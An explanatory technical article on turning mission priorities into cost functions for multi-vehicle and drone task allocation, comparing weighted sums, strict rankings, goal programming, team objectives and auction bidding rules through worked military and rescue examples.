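# Turning mission priorities into cost functions for multi-vehicle task allocation

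## From a commander's priorities to a number a planner can maximise

Multi-vehicle task allocation means deciding which vehicle in a team does which task, and in what order. The vehicles may be drones, ground robots, ambulances or missiles. In the military case, a commander states the mission's purpose and which parts matter most, and software (the planner) turns that into a list of tasks for each vehicle. *The Application of Market-based Multi-Robot Task Allocation to Ambulance Dispatch* (2020) describes the aim as an assignment that makes the whole mission efficient "by some measure". Somebody has to supply that measure before the planner can start.

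### Why software does the choosing

With three drones and three tasks, one task each, there are six possible plans, and a commander can look at all of them. The number grows quickly with four drones and ten tasks if each drone can do any number of tasks. Order matters, because flying to A and then B may take longer than flying to B and then A. Ten tasks can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each ordering can be split into four lists, some possibly empty, in 286 ways. That makes a little over a billion plans, which would take about 33 years to check at one plan a second. With twenty tasks and the same four drones, there are around 4 × 10²¹ plans, and a computer checking a billion plans a second would need more than 100,000 years.

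Loo, O'Donald and Whiteman (1970) noted that the computation grows factorially with the size of the problem, and that making allocations by hand took weeks. They wrote a program that generated thousands of allocations and kept a satisfactory one.

Some versions are easy, though. If each vehicle gets exactly one task and the tasks don't affect each other, fast methods always find the best plan. The classic one is from Kuhn (1955), in *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem*. The problem gets harder when the value of a task depends on what else is in the plan. For example, a second task adds little travel if it lies on the way to the first, and a second missile adds little if the first has probably destroyed the target. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems*, call the general problem NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows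 an algorithm that solves every large case exactly in reasonable time.

There are two main families of method. *Incentive-Compatible and Distributed Allocation for Robotic Service Provision Through Contract Theory* (2024) labels them optimisation-based and market-based.

In central optimisation, one computer collects all the data, including positions, fuel and the task list, and searches for the best plan for the whole team. Exact methods guarantee that no better plan exists, while heuristics give up that guarantee for speed. Central optimisation has the advantage of using information about the whole problem, but the computer is a single point of failure that an enemy could destroy or jam, and every vehicle has to keep reporting to it.

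In an auction, each vehicle uses its own position and equipment to calculate a number for each task, then broadcasts it as a bid. The best bid wins the task. Bids are tiny, and the lecture slides *Multi-robot Coordination and Task Allocation* (Ramamoorthy, 2012) note that auctions compress information into bids that the robots can calculate in parallel. However, auctions that need little computation and communication usually find a good plan, not the best one. *CC-OPI* (2026), which deals with drone swarms on poor radio links, describes auctions as a mainstream solution for distributed coordination, but reports that the quality of the standard ones drops substantially once communication gets bad enough.

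The distinction between the families is not strict. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024) points out that a single computer can also run an auction. The choice of family matters less for priorities than one might expect, because both need the same numbers as inputs.

### The vocabulary

An *objective function* is a formula that gives every possible plan one number. The planner looks for the plan with the highest number if the formula measures something good (a *score*), or the lowest if it measures something bad (a *cost*). Putting a minus sign in front of a score turns it into a cost, and vice versa.

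A recent military example contains most of the other terms. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, study how a group of armed platforms can share out weapons among targets without a central commander. Slightly simplified, their planner minimises

$$J = \sum_j w_j P_j + \sum_k c_k$$

Here $P_j$ is the probability that target $j$ survives, and $w_j$ is its priority *weight*, which Mammadov and colleagues describe as the target's strategic importance. The second sum adds up the cost $c_k$ of every weapon the plan uses. Each weapon can go to at most one target. This is a *constraint*, a condition every plan must meet whatever its score.

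Suppose one target has weight 10, and each weapon costs 2 and has an even chance of destroying it. With no weapons sent, $J$ is 10. One weapon lowers it to 5 + 2 = 7, and two lower it to 2.5 + 4 = 6.5. A third would raise it to 7.25, so the planner sends two. If the target's weight is 20, the planner sends three. If the weight is 3, it sends none, because the first weapon would add 2 in cost and reduce the expected surviving weight by only 1.5.

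The weight sets how much one objective or task counts against the others and, in this formula, against ammunition. The formula adds surviving targets and spent weapons into one sum, which makes sense only if both are in the same unit. Someone who enters a weight of 10 and a cost of 2 is saying that destroying this target for certain is worth five weapons. That is an *exchange rate*, meaning how much of one thing a plan may give up for one unit of another.

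The same arithmetic produces the bids. Mammadov and colleagues have each platform bid its marginal return, which is how much one more weapon would improve the total. In the example, the first weapon's bid would be 3 and the second's 0.5. Each platform knows only its own weapons, but they all share a list of targets with a value for each, so every bidder has the weights even though no one is in charge.

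The weights can enter a bid in other ways. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue design whose central version uses a weighted sum of progress on each task. In the auction version, each group multiplies its expected progress by the same weight before it bids. The drones in *Hierarchical Task Offloading and Trajectory Optimization in Low-Altitude Intelligent Networks* (2025) bid from a formula with one weight on energy and another on completed tasks. A designer who switches from a central planner to an auction therefore still has to choose weights, which the bidders then apply.

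*Utility* is the least precisely defined of these terms. It roughly means how good a task or plan is for a vehicle once everything is counted. The simplest version comes from *Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System* (2024), where the cost of a task is the distance to it, utility is minus the cost, and robots bid their utility. The nearest robot therefore wins, regardless of how important the task is. *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) builds utility from a reward for completing the task and a cost for getting there, so an important task can justify a long flight.

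*Reward* has two meanings. In auction papers like that one, it is the credit for finishing a task, which makes it similar to a weight. In machine learning, it is the number a system receives during training and learns to increase. The two are related because a designer has to choose both, but a planner computes its plan from a given formula, while a learning system has to discover by trial and error what increases the number.

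The literature on this is unsystematic, partly because researchers developed it by building systems. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, complained that most work on the problem until then had been ad hoc and empirical.

### Target values since the 1950s

The military version of the problem predates the robots. In his 1955 paper, Kuhn sought the assignment of people to jobs with the largest total score, given a score for each person at each job. He began by assuming "that numerical scores are available".

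Two years later, at a March 1957 conference on linear programming in Princeton, Merrill Flood proposed a version with targets, according to *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*, a letter published in 1959. His model was hard to solve because the effects of several weapons on one target don't simply add up. Manne (1957) found a way round this in *A Target Assignment Problem*. The version published in *Operations Research* the next year, *A Target-Assignment Problem*, presents the model as closely related to the problem of assigning personnel, and shows that linear programming (a standard technique for problems in which everything does add up) usually gets close to the right answer.

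*On Optimum Target Assignments* (1959) treats one case where only the number of targets the weapons destroy matters, and another where each target has its own value. Those values are "assumed known".

The field settled on the second case. Its standard form, now called the weapon-target assignment problem, appears in Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, as

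$$\text{minimise } \sum_j V_j \prod_i q_{ij}^{x_{ij}}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the number of weapons of type $i$ sent to target $j$, $q_{ij}$ is the chance that the target survives one of them, and $V_j$ is the value of the target. The constraint is that the plan can't use more weapons of any type than there are. Multiplying the survival chances gives the probability that the target survives everything sent at it, and multiplying by $V_j$ gives the value the enemy can expect to keep.

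Under the formula, a 50% chance of destroying a target worth 20 counts as much as certain destruction of a target worth 10. An officer who assigns these values to two targets accepts that trade-off, knowingly or not.

Most of the effort since then has gone into solving the formula. Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no earlier exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Theirs solved cases with 80 of each, and got almost optimal plans for 200 of each within seconds. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) cites a newer exact method that solves large cases "in seconds".

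The values themselves have received less scrutiny. Kuhn assumed his scores, the 1959 paper assumed its target values, and Ahuja and colleagues introduce $V_j$ in half a sentence. This division of labour is reasonable, because a mathematician can't tell a general what a bridge is worth, and no plan can be called best without some values. But a proof of optimality shows only that a plan is best according to the formula. If the values are wrong, a better solver will find the wrong plan faster and still prove it optimal.

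### One drone, one hour

Weights can misrepresent a commander's priorities even in a small case. Suppose a commander has one drone with one hour of flying time. The drone can spend the hour confirming a suspected radar, which the commander has called the top priority, or photographing four road junctions at 15 minutes each. A staff officer gives the radar a weight of 10 and each junction a weight of 3. The radar has the highest single weight, but a planner that maximises the total would photograph the junctions, because together they score 12.

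The planner adds up the weights of the tasks in each plan. The radar plan scores 10 and the junction plan scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, so the drone photographs the junctions and the radar is not observed.

There is no bug here, and the plan is optimal. If anything went wrong, it was when the officer wrote down the weights. "The radar is more important than a junction" ranks the two without specifying how much more important the radar is. Weights of 10 and 3 make one radar worth three and a third junctions. The commander never gave that ratio, so the officer had to make it up because the planner can't add the values of different targets without it.

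Here are some other weights that the officer could have chosen. Every row puts the radar above any single junction, as the commander asked.

| Radar | Each junction | Score of radar plan | Score of four junctions | The drone goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 12 | the junctions |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 120 | the junctions |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 36 | the junctions |
| 13 | 3 | 13 | 12 | the radar |
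| 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 | the radar |

Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the plan, so only the ratio between the weights matters. The commander's order implies a ratio above 1, but the drone's destination depends on whether the ratio is above 4. Between 1 and 4, the weights match the commander's ranking of the individual tasks, but the plan still leaves the top task undone.

The 4 is the number of junctions the drone can visit in an hour and has nothing to do with the commander's wishes. If a headwind slows the drone so that it can reach only three, the junctions score 9 and the radar scores 10, so the drone goes to the radar, even though the commander's priorities and the officer's weights haven't changed. An officer who tested the weights on a windy day would have concluded that they worked.

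Whether the junction plan is a mistake depends on what the commander meant. The commander may have meant that the radar comes first, however many junctions the drone has to skip. In that case the order needed some form other than a weight, such as a strict ranking or a constraint that the drone must visit the radar. Or the commander may have meant only that the radar matters more than any one junction, and would accept four junctions instead. "Top priority" fits both readings. Assigning weights would expose this ambiguity if someone then asked the commander which reading was right, but in the example nobody does.

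A second assumption in the sum is that the fourth junction is worth as much as the first. If all four lie on one road and two photographs would show whether a column is moving along it, then 12 is too high, and no single weight per junction will be right for both two junctions and four.

All this is easy to work out by hand for one drone and five tasks, but four drones and ten tasks allow about a billion plans, and the commander sees only one of them. A plan that sacrifices the top priority for lower ones looks much like any other plan.

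How much this matters in practice depends on several empirical questions. Some are about formulas, such as which of them can express absolute priority for one goal, and what happens to a priority once there are deadlines, rival bidders and vehicles that may not come back. Another is how far a weight can be off before the plan changes, since rough guesses will do if the margin is usually wide. Others are about people. Can commanders and operators state an exchange rate between goals when asked, and can one be inferred from their past decisions if they never stated it? Learning systems and language models can now write the formula in place of a staff officer, but do they choose better numbers? Finally, when an army in an actual war assigns points to targets, do its drone units pursue what the army wanted or just the points?

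## Weighted sums, strict rankings and targets: what each can express

The officer in the radar example used a *weighted sum*, which is the simplest and commonest way to combine objectives. If $z_i(x)$ measures how well plan $x$ does on objective $i$, and $w_i$ is that objective's weight, the planner looks for the plan with the highest

$$\sum_i w_i z_i(x)$$

The weights set the exchange rate between objectives. Giving up one unit of objective 1 improves the weighted sum if the plan gains more than $w_1/w_2$ units of objective 2. This rate is the same however much of each objective the plan already has.

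Weighted sums are useful because they leave the set of possible plans unchanged and often reduce the problem to an ordinary one with a single objective (*The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, 2019). For example, Kuhn's method for assigning people to jobs works just as well when each score is a weighted sum of speed and quality.

If all the weights are positive, the plan with the highest weighted sum is also always *efficient*, meaning that no other plan does better on one objective without doing worse on another. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) gives the short proof. If another plan were at least as good on every objective and better on one, its weighted sum would be higher, which contradicts the assumption that the first plan had the highest sum.

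### Adding kilometres to minutes

Suppose plan A requires 40 km of flying and reaches the last target after 30 minutes, while plan B requires 46 km and takes 20 minutes. Distance and time are both costs, and the officer gives each a weight of 1. In kilometres and minutes, A costs 70 and B costs 66, so the planner chooses B. If the software stores distances in metres, A costs 40,030 and B costs 46,020, so the planner chooses A.

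The usual remedy is *normalisation*, which converts every objective to a common scale before the weights are applied. *An Improved Multi-Objective Programming with Augmented ε-Constraint Method*, a paper on routing hazardous waste, divides each objective by its best achievable value. If 40 km and 20 minutes are the best achievable, A's cost is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and B's is 1.15 + 1 = 2.15. B now has the lower cost whatever the units. But this method fails if the best achievable value is zero, as it was for pickup delay in *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), where some plans for assigning couriers at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway had no delay.

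Another method subtracts the best value and divides by the range between best and worst, so someone has to decide what the worst is. Suppose an engineer enters ranges of 40 to 60 km and 20 to 40 minutes. A costs 0 for distance plus 0.5 for time, and B costs 0.3 for distance plus 0 for time, so the planner chooses B. If the engineer enters 80 minutes as the worst time instead of 40, A's cost drops to 0.17, B's stays at 0.3, and the planner chooses A.

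The officer's weights are 1 and 1 in both cases, but dividing an objective by its range has the same effect as dividing its weight by that range. Saving a minute is worth flying an extra kilometre with the shorter range, but only a third of a kilometre with the longer one. Whoever enters the ranges is therefore also setting priorities, probably without realising it. "Time and distance matter equally" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much time and how much distance.

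### Plans that no weights can select

Weights have a more basic limitation that no choice of scale can fix. Suppose a drone team has to watch two sectors, and the objectives are the hours of coverage in the north and in the south. The team can spend the whole day in the north, which scores (10, 0), or in the south, which scores (0, 10). If it splits the day, it loses time in transit and gets only 4 hours in each sector, which scores (4, 4).

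The split plan is efficient, because each of the others is worse in one of the sectors. A commander who needs some coverage of both would choose it immediately. Yet no weights can make the planner choose it. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so let the north have weight $w$ and the south $1-w$. The scores are then

$$10w \text{ (north)}, \qquad 10(1-w) \text{ (south)}, \qquad 4w + 4(1-w) = 4 \text{ (split)}$$

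The north and south scores always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the split plan loses.

This is because the average of the two extreme plans is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) in both sectors. No single day can produce (5, 5), but a weighted sum gives it a score halfway between the extremes' scores, so at least one extreme must score as well as (5, 5) and better than (4, 4). *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) states the general result that the method misses efficient plans that a mixture of other efficient plans would beat. If the split gave 6 hours in each sector, equal weights would select it.

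An officer who tried to fix this by adjusting the weights would see the whole team switch from south to north as $w$ passed 0.5, with no intermediate plan. Emmerich and Deutz describe this more generally, explaining that when the efficient plans have this shape, weighted sums tend to produce only plans that are best on one objective.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives a condition under which every efficient plan has weights that select it. Roughly, for any mixture of two plans, some real plan must match or beat it. Task allocation often fails this condition, because a drone either takes a task or doesn't. According to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019), weighted sums may miss most efficient plans in problems with whole-number decisions.

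In *An Efficient Application of Goal Programming to Tackle Multiobjective Problems*, Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and colleagues (2025) wanted to work back from a decision-maker's preferred vehicle-routing plan to weights that would select it. Since such weights may not exist, they settled for weights under which the preferred plan beats as many alternatives as possible.

The loss doesn't always matter. If the mission repeats every day, the team can alternate between north and south and average 5 hours a day in each sector, which is better than splitting every day. But if the commander needs to know today whether anything is crossing either sector, the average doesn't help.

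There is a formula that can select the split plan. It sets a reference level $r_i$ for each objective and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_x \; \max_i \; w_i \,\bigl(r_i - z_i(x)\bigr)$$

With a reference of 10 hours in each sector and equal weights, the north plan has a cost of 10 because it falls 10 hours short in the south, and the south plan has the same cost. The split plan falls 6 hours short in both sectors, so it has the lowest cost, 6. If one sector's weight is more than five thirds of the other's, the lowest-cost plan sends the whole team to that sector instead. Emmerich and Deutz call this method Chebychev scalarization and report that with a suitable reference point it can reach every efficient plan.

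This formula counts only the largest shortfall, so a plan with 4 hours in the north and 7 in the south also has a cost of 6, even though it is plainly better than 4 and 4. The standard way to break such ties is to add a very small multiple of the ordinary sum. The weights also stop being exchange rates, because an extra hour in the better-covered sector barely lowers the cost. The formula is no longer a sum over tasks, so fast methods like Kuhn's don't directly apply.

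### Strict ranking

If the commander in the radar example meant that no number of junctions could outweigh the radar, a *strict ranking* expresses exactly that. The planner first finds the best achievable value $v_1^*$ of the top objective. It then solves

$$\max_x \; z_2(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_1(x) = v_1^*$$

and continues down the list in the same way. If the top objective is the number of radars confirmed, the radar plan scores 1 and the junction plan scores 0. The drone goes to the radar whether it could have photographed four junctions or forty.

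A large enough weight on the top objective has the same effect as a strict ranking. In the radar example, any weight above 12 is enough. In general, the weight times the smallest possible gain on the top objective must exceed the largest possible loss on everything below it.

This threshold changes with the number of junctions within reach, as it did in the headwind, and rises quickly as priority levels are added. If the officer also wants to save distance, at a weight of 1 per kilometre, and plans can differ by up to 50 km, each junction needs a weight above 50. With junctions at 51, the radar needs a weight above 4 × 51 + 50 = 254, whereas a ranking requires none of these calculations.

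A weighted sum needs a larger weight to reproduce a strict ranking when the top objective is measured more finely. If that objective is the probability of confirming the radar, and two plans can differ by as little as 0.001, the threshold for the weight rises from 12 to 12,000. A drawback of strict ranking is that even a gain of 0.1 percentage points in that probability justifies skipping all four junctions.

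Ceyhan's courier data contain a real case. Just Eat Takeaway's dispatch software can use either a weighted sum or a strict ranking, depending on what the business wants in each market. Ceyhan ran both on a snapshot of one city with 449 orders and 284 couriers:

| Rule | Total pickup delay (min) | Total delivery delay (min) | Total travel to pickups (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4 | 368 | 476 |
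| Pickup delay ranked first | 0 | 2,034 | 853 |

The ranking reduced pickup delay by four minutes across the whole city but made customers wait an extra 1,666 minutes in total, or almost four minutes per order. The solver doesn't guarantee the best plan, so another plan may get pickup delay to zero with less extra waiting. Still, the top level of the ranking doesn't penalize customer waiting.

In a strict ranking, the influence of lower objectives depends on how often plans tie on the top one. The number of radars confirmed is a small whole number, so many plans will tie on it and the lower objectives will often decide between them. When the top objective is a probability or a total in minutes, exact ties are rare and the lower objectives have almost no influence. A steady supply of top-priority tasks can also keep lower-priority ones waiting indefinitely.

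A constraint can relax the strict ranking. The manager could accept any plan with at most 5 minutes of pickup delay and minimise delivery delay among those. Another of Ceyhan's runs found a plan with 4 minutes of pickup delay and only 285 minutes of delivery delay, so this rule would have kept delivery delay to 285 minutes or less. The company's software didn't support such limits, however. Constraints can also select plans that weighted sums miss. If the commander requires at least 3 hours in the south and maximises hours in the north, the team splits its day. But if the commander requires at least 5 hours in each sector, no plan qualifies and the planner returns nothing.

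### Targets

*Goal programming* avoids that dead end by treating the levels as targets that a plan may miss at a price. *Solving Inverse Problems for Steady-State Equations using A Multiple Criteria Model* (2019) traces the method to Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson in 1955. For objectives where more is better, the planner solves

$$\min_{x,\,s} \; \sum_i w_i s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i(x) + s_i \ge g_i, \quad s_i \ge 0$$

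Here $g_i$ is the target for objective $i$ and $s_i$ is the shortfall. A plan that meets a target has a shortfall of zero and gets no credit for exceeding the target. The full version adds a second variable for overshooting, which is useful when exceeding the target is also bad, as with arriving too early.

The table below applies this to the two sectors, with equal weights throughout. The planner picks the highest number in the weighted-sum column and the lowest in the other three.

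| Plan | Hours (north, south) | Weighted sum | Largest shortfall from 10 | Total shortfall, targets of 4 | Total shortfall, targets of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All north | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Split | (4, 4) | 8 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| All south | (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 4 | 9 |

With targets of 4 hours, the split plan meets both and wins. With targets of 9 hours, it loses and the team abandons one sector; the switch comes at 8 hours. Asking for more coverage in both sectors therefore leaves one with none, which a commander is unlikely to expect. At 10 hours or more, no plan exceeds either target, so the total shortfall equals a constant minus the weighted sum. Goal programming is then equivalent to a weighted sum and cannot select the plans that a weighted sum misses.

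Targets can also be too low. Suppose the wind drops, and splitting the day now gives 6 hours in each sector. The old schedule, with 4 hours in each, is still possible. Both plans meet targets of 4 hours, so both have zero shortfall, and the planner may return either. *The Efficacy of Utility Functions for Multicriteria Hospital Case-Mix Planning* (2023) describes the same problem in deciding how many patients of each type a hospital should treat, and notes that once the goals are achievable, the method does not reward exceeding them. Pinheiro and colleagues call such targets "pessimistic". The report would show every target met, so nothing in it would alert the officer to the problem.

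*A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019) describes one repair, which is to test whether the resulting plan is efficient and, if it isn't, to look for an efficient one in a second step. In the example, the planner could apply a strict ranking, first minimising the shortfall from the targets and then maximising total hours among the plans that tie.

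Whether stopping at the target is a fault depends on what the target means. If 4 hours are enough to detect any crossing, the extra two are worth little and the drones can stop. If the officer chose 4 because it seemed about the most the team could manage, the planner loses coverage the commander wanted.

Targets cause a different problem when combined with the largest-shortfall formula. Pinheiro and colleagues use this formula for delivery routes with five objectives, including total distance and total delay. They divide each objective by its target and minimise the largest of the five ratios. They warn that one over-optimistic target can become a bottleneck for the others. For example, if the target for delay is 10 minutes but no plan can get below 30, the largest ratio is at least 3, so the total distance can rise to three times its target without making the score worse.

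One sensible way to set targets is to have the planner solve one representative day thoroughly and produce a range of efficient plans. The decision-maker picks one, and its values become the targets for other days. This lets the decision-maker choose between actual plans instead of specifying numbers directly, but it relies on the other days being similar. The same targets are too lax on an easier day and unattainable on a harder one.

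### What current drone planners use

*Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (Shakeel, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of seven normalised objectives to distribute 50 simulated rescue drones over ten regions. Five of the objectives are costs: mission time, energy, rescue delay, poor communication and uneven workload. The other two are benefits, including the coverage of victims.

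An eighth weight applies to a term that is effectively goal programming. Each region has a required level of rescue capability, and the term adds a penalty for every unit of shortfall. The planner may therefore leave a region short of drones if that saves enough time or energy elsewhere, and the eighth weight determines how large the saving must be.

Shakeel and colleagues require the first seven weights to add up to 1 and the eighth to be positive. They give no values for the weights, no reasons for preferring some values over others, and no results with different values. They also don't give the ranges used to scale the seven normalised objectives, and these ranges act as weights too. The rest of the design has more weights, for example in the formulas for a region's needs, a drone's capability and the choice of route, which brings the total to 33, all without values.

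This makes the results hard to interpret. Shakeel and colleagues report a mission success rate of about 98%, against 93% for a simple greedy method. Perhaps the planner would do as well with almost any reasonable weights. But nobody can work out from the paper how much energy the planner would spend to cover one more victim, which a commander would presumably want to know before using it.

*CC-OPI*, the planner for drone swarms on poor radio links, uses a strict ranking as its reference. The ranking puts the number of assigned tasks first and total arrival time second, with deadlines as constraints. Total arrival time can't be the only objective, because it is lowest when no drone does anything. A weighted sum could also fix this, but someone would have to decide how many minutes of waiting one more rescue is worth, which the ranking makes unnecessary.

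However, *CC-OPI* gives little justification for its ranking. It cites an earlier method for the top objective and argues that deadlines are mandatory because rescue is urgent. It also counts every task as one, which gives food and medicine deliveries equal weight even though the formula shows no weights.

The paper's simulations give some idea of how much farther drones may fly when the number of tasks comes first. With perfect communication, 10 drones and 30 tasks, a standard method called Performance Impact, designed to keep total arrival time low, completed 84% of the reachable tasks with 58 km of flying. A variant that maximises the number of assigned tasks completed 90% with 107 km. That is at most about two more deliveries for almost twice the distance. This is a clear improvement under the ranking, but the simulated drones have unlimited endurance, so the extra 50 km does not limit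 them as it would in a real operation.

The drones in *CC-OPI* don't optimise the ranking itself, because none of them has complete information. Each one uses local estimates and a large bonus for urgent tasks that no other drone is attending to. *CC-OPI* tested bonuses from 500 to 20,000 and got identical results, as the radar arithmetic would predict for any weight above its threshold. However, the test provides little evidence about the value of the bonus, since removing it lowered the completion rate by less than one percentage point.

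A planner can also leave a stated objective out of its formula. In *Flying by Inference*, Arshid, Krayani and colleagues (2026) say that their allocation should balance the workload among drones and minimise travel cost. Their formula adds the drones' total flight distance to penalties for problems such as collision risk and unvisited targets, but it has no term for balance. All the drones share one depot, and the constraints allow any of them to stay there. Under this formula, having one drone visit all the targets is therefore at least as good as any plan that shares out the work.

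## Shortest total, earliest finish or shortest average wait: the choice of team objective

Adding up the drones' distances, as *Flying by Inference* does, is only one way to combine their routes. If $L_r$ is the length of drone $r$'s route, $a_j$ is the time at which a drone reaches target $j$, and $m$ is the number of targets, the three usual team objectives are

$$\text{min-sum: } \min \sum_r L_r \qquad \text{min-max: } \min \max_r L_r \qquad \text{min-average: } \min \frac{1}{m}\sum_j a_j$$

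*Min-sum* minimises the total distance travelled and so, roughly, the total energy used. *Min-max* minimises the longest single route, so that the whole job finishes as early as possible. *Min-average* minimises the average time until a drone reaches a target. *Tutorial on Auction-Based Agent Coordination* (Dias, Jones, Kalra and colleagues, 2006) matches min-sum with planetary exploration, min-max with facility surveillance and mine clearing, and min-average with search and rescue.

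Under all three objectives, the team has to visit every target, so a weight for visiting a target adds the same amount to every plan and can't change which plan is best. The best plan depends on how the formula combines the routes or arrival times.

### A junction and a lone target

In both of the following examples, the drones fly at the same constant speed and don't have to return, so kilometres also measure time.

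Suppose two drones start at one end of a 10 km road and must follow it because the airspace on either side is closed. The road ends at a junction, with one target 4 km to the left and another 4 km to the right. One drone can visit both by flying 10 + 4 + 8 = 22 km. If they split the targets, each flies 14 km.

| Plan | Total distance (km) | Longest route (km) | Average arrival (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
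| One drone visits both targets | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Each drone visits one target | 28 | 14 | 14 |

A min-sum planner sends one drone and leaves the other on the ground. Under min-max or min-average, both drones fly.

Using the second drone adds 6 km of flying but shortens the longest route by 8 km, so the job finishes sooner. Choosing a team objective therefore sets an exchange rate between energy and time. An officer could make that rate explicit by minimising the total distance plus $\lambda$ times the longest route. The second drone then flies if $\lambda$ is above 0.75. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives min-sum, and a very large $\lambda$ gives roughly min-max.

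Like the largest-shortfall formula, min-max can produce ties. If a third drone has to fly 30 km to a target elsewhere, the longest route is 30 km whether one or two drones go to the junction, so the planner may return either plan.

The second example has only one drone. A lone target lies 4 km to the west, and five targets lie close together 5 km to the east. Visiting the lone target first takes 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 km, and visiting the five first takes 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 km. With a single drone, the total distance and the longest route are the same, so min-sum and min-max both put the lone target first.

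Min-average reverses the order. If the drone goes west first, it reaches the lone target at 4 km and the other five at 13 km, for an average of 11.5 km. If it goes east first, it reaches the five at 5 km and the average drops to 6.5 km, but it doesn't reach the lone target until 14 km.

The lone target comes last because it is alone, not because anyone ranked it below the others. Going east first delays it by 10 km but saves 8 km for each of the other five. Even two targets in the east would be enough to put the east first. Going east first is probably right if all six are casualties, but it is wrong if the lone target is a casualty and the five are parked trucks. In that case, the officer needs to weight the casualty's arrival time more than 4 times as heavily as a truck's.

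### Turning a team objective into a bid

A central planner can minimise any of these formulas directly, at least for small teams. In an auction, no drone has the whole plan, so the designer needs a bid that each drone can calculate alone and that still serves the team objective.

The simplest auction for which this works well is the *sequential single-item auction*, which Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006) describe in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*. In each round, every robot bids on the unassigned targets, and the robot with the lowest bid overall wins the target it bid on. The robots then recalculate their bids to account for the targets they have already won, and the rounds continue until every target is assigned. Finally, each robot flies the shortest route it can find through its targets.

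Auctioning targets in rounds avoids the problems of two other designs. In a *parallel* auction, the robots bid on all targets at once, so a robot can't lower its bid on a target next to one it is about to win. In a *combinatorial* auction, the robots bid on every possible set of targets, which gives the best plan but requires 1,023 bids from each robot when there are ten targets.

How much should a robot bid? Tovey, Lagoudakis and colleagues (2005), in *Generation of Bidding Rules for Auction-Based Robot Coordination*, proposed the first systematic way to derive the answer from the team objective. In each round, the auction should make the award that raises the team's cost the least. For min-sum, the robot therefore bids the increase in the length of its own route:

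$$\text{bid}(r,t) = PC(r,\, T_r \cup \{t\}) - PC(r,\, T_r)$$

$T_r$ is the set of targets robot $r$ already has, and $PC$ is the length of the robot's shortest route through a set of targets. For min-average, the robot bids the increase in the sum of its arrival times. For min-max, it bids the full length of its new route, $PC(r, T_r \cup \{t\})$.

A robot can apply the min-max rule without information about the length of the other routes. After an award, the team's longest route is either the old longest route or the winner's new one, so awarding the task to the robot with the shortest new route keeps the longest as short as that round allows.

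At the junction, both drones bid 14 on both targets in the first round under all three rules. Say drone A wins the left target. The second round, for the right target, goes as follows:

| Bidding rule | Drone A bids | Drone B bids | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-sum | 22 − 14 = 8 | 14 | A |
| Min-max | 22 | 14 | B |
| Min-average | (14 + 22) − 14 = 22 | 14 | B |

The auctions reproduce the central planner's choices here, and the only difference between them is how A calculates one number.

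Tovey and colleagues present the method as letting designers concentrate on the team objective, since the bidding rule then follows automatically. More recently, *Auction-Consensus Algorithm with Learned Bidding Scheme for Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Tarawneh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written bids of a related auction with learned ones, because greedy bids often lead to poor allocations.

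### How far an auction can miss

A sequential auction never takes back an award, so a poor early award can lead to a poor final plan. Koenig and colleagues give an example with two robots and two targets spaced 1 km apart on a line, in the order robot 1, target 1, robot 2, target 2. The best plan sends robot 1 to target 1 and robot 2 to target 2, for a total of 2 km. But both robots are 1 km from target 1, so either could win it. If robot 2 does, it also wins target 2, with a bid of 2 km against robot 1's 3 km. The total is then 3 km, or 1.5 times the best. With the same first award, the longest route is 3 times the best under the min-max rule, and the average arrival time is twice the best under the min-average rule.

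*Simple Auctions with Performance Guarantees for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Lagoudakis, Berhault and colleagues, 2004) proved that, for min-sum, a simple auction of this kind never produces more than twice the smallest possible total distance. *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) extended the analysis to other bidding rules and team objectives. Koenig and colleagues show that parallel auctions have no such limit for min-sum and can exceed the smallest total by any factor.

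The factor of 2 comes from a limit on the winning bid in each round. Suppose the shortest link between any unassigned target and any point already on some robot's list (its start or a target it has won) has length $d$. That robot could fly from the point to the target and straight back, which adds at most $2d$ to its route, so the winning bid is at most $2d$. Over all the rounds, these links add up to no more than the length of the shortest network that connects every target to some robot. The best set of routes is also such a network, so it is at least as long. The auction's total is therefore at most twice the best total.

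This argument holds only if travel costs are the same for every robot and in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Mixed teams do not meet the first condition. *Sequential single-item auction improvements for heterogeneous multi-robot routing* (Sullivan, Grainger and Cazzolato, 2019) notes that the standard auction is less efficient for mixed teams, and reports improvements of up to 20% in energy and completion time from new rules.

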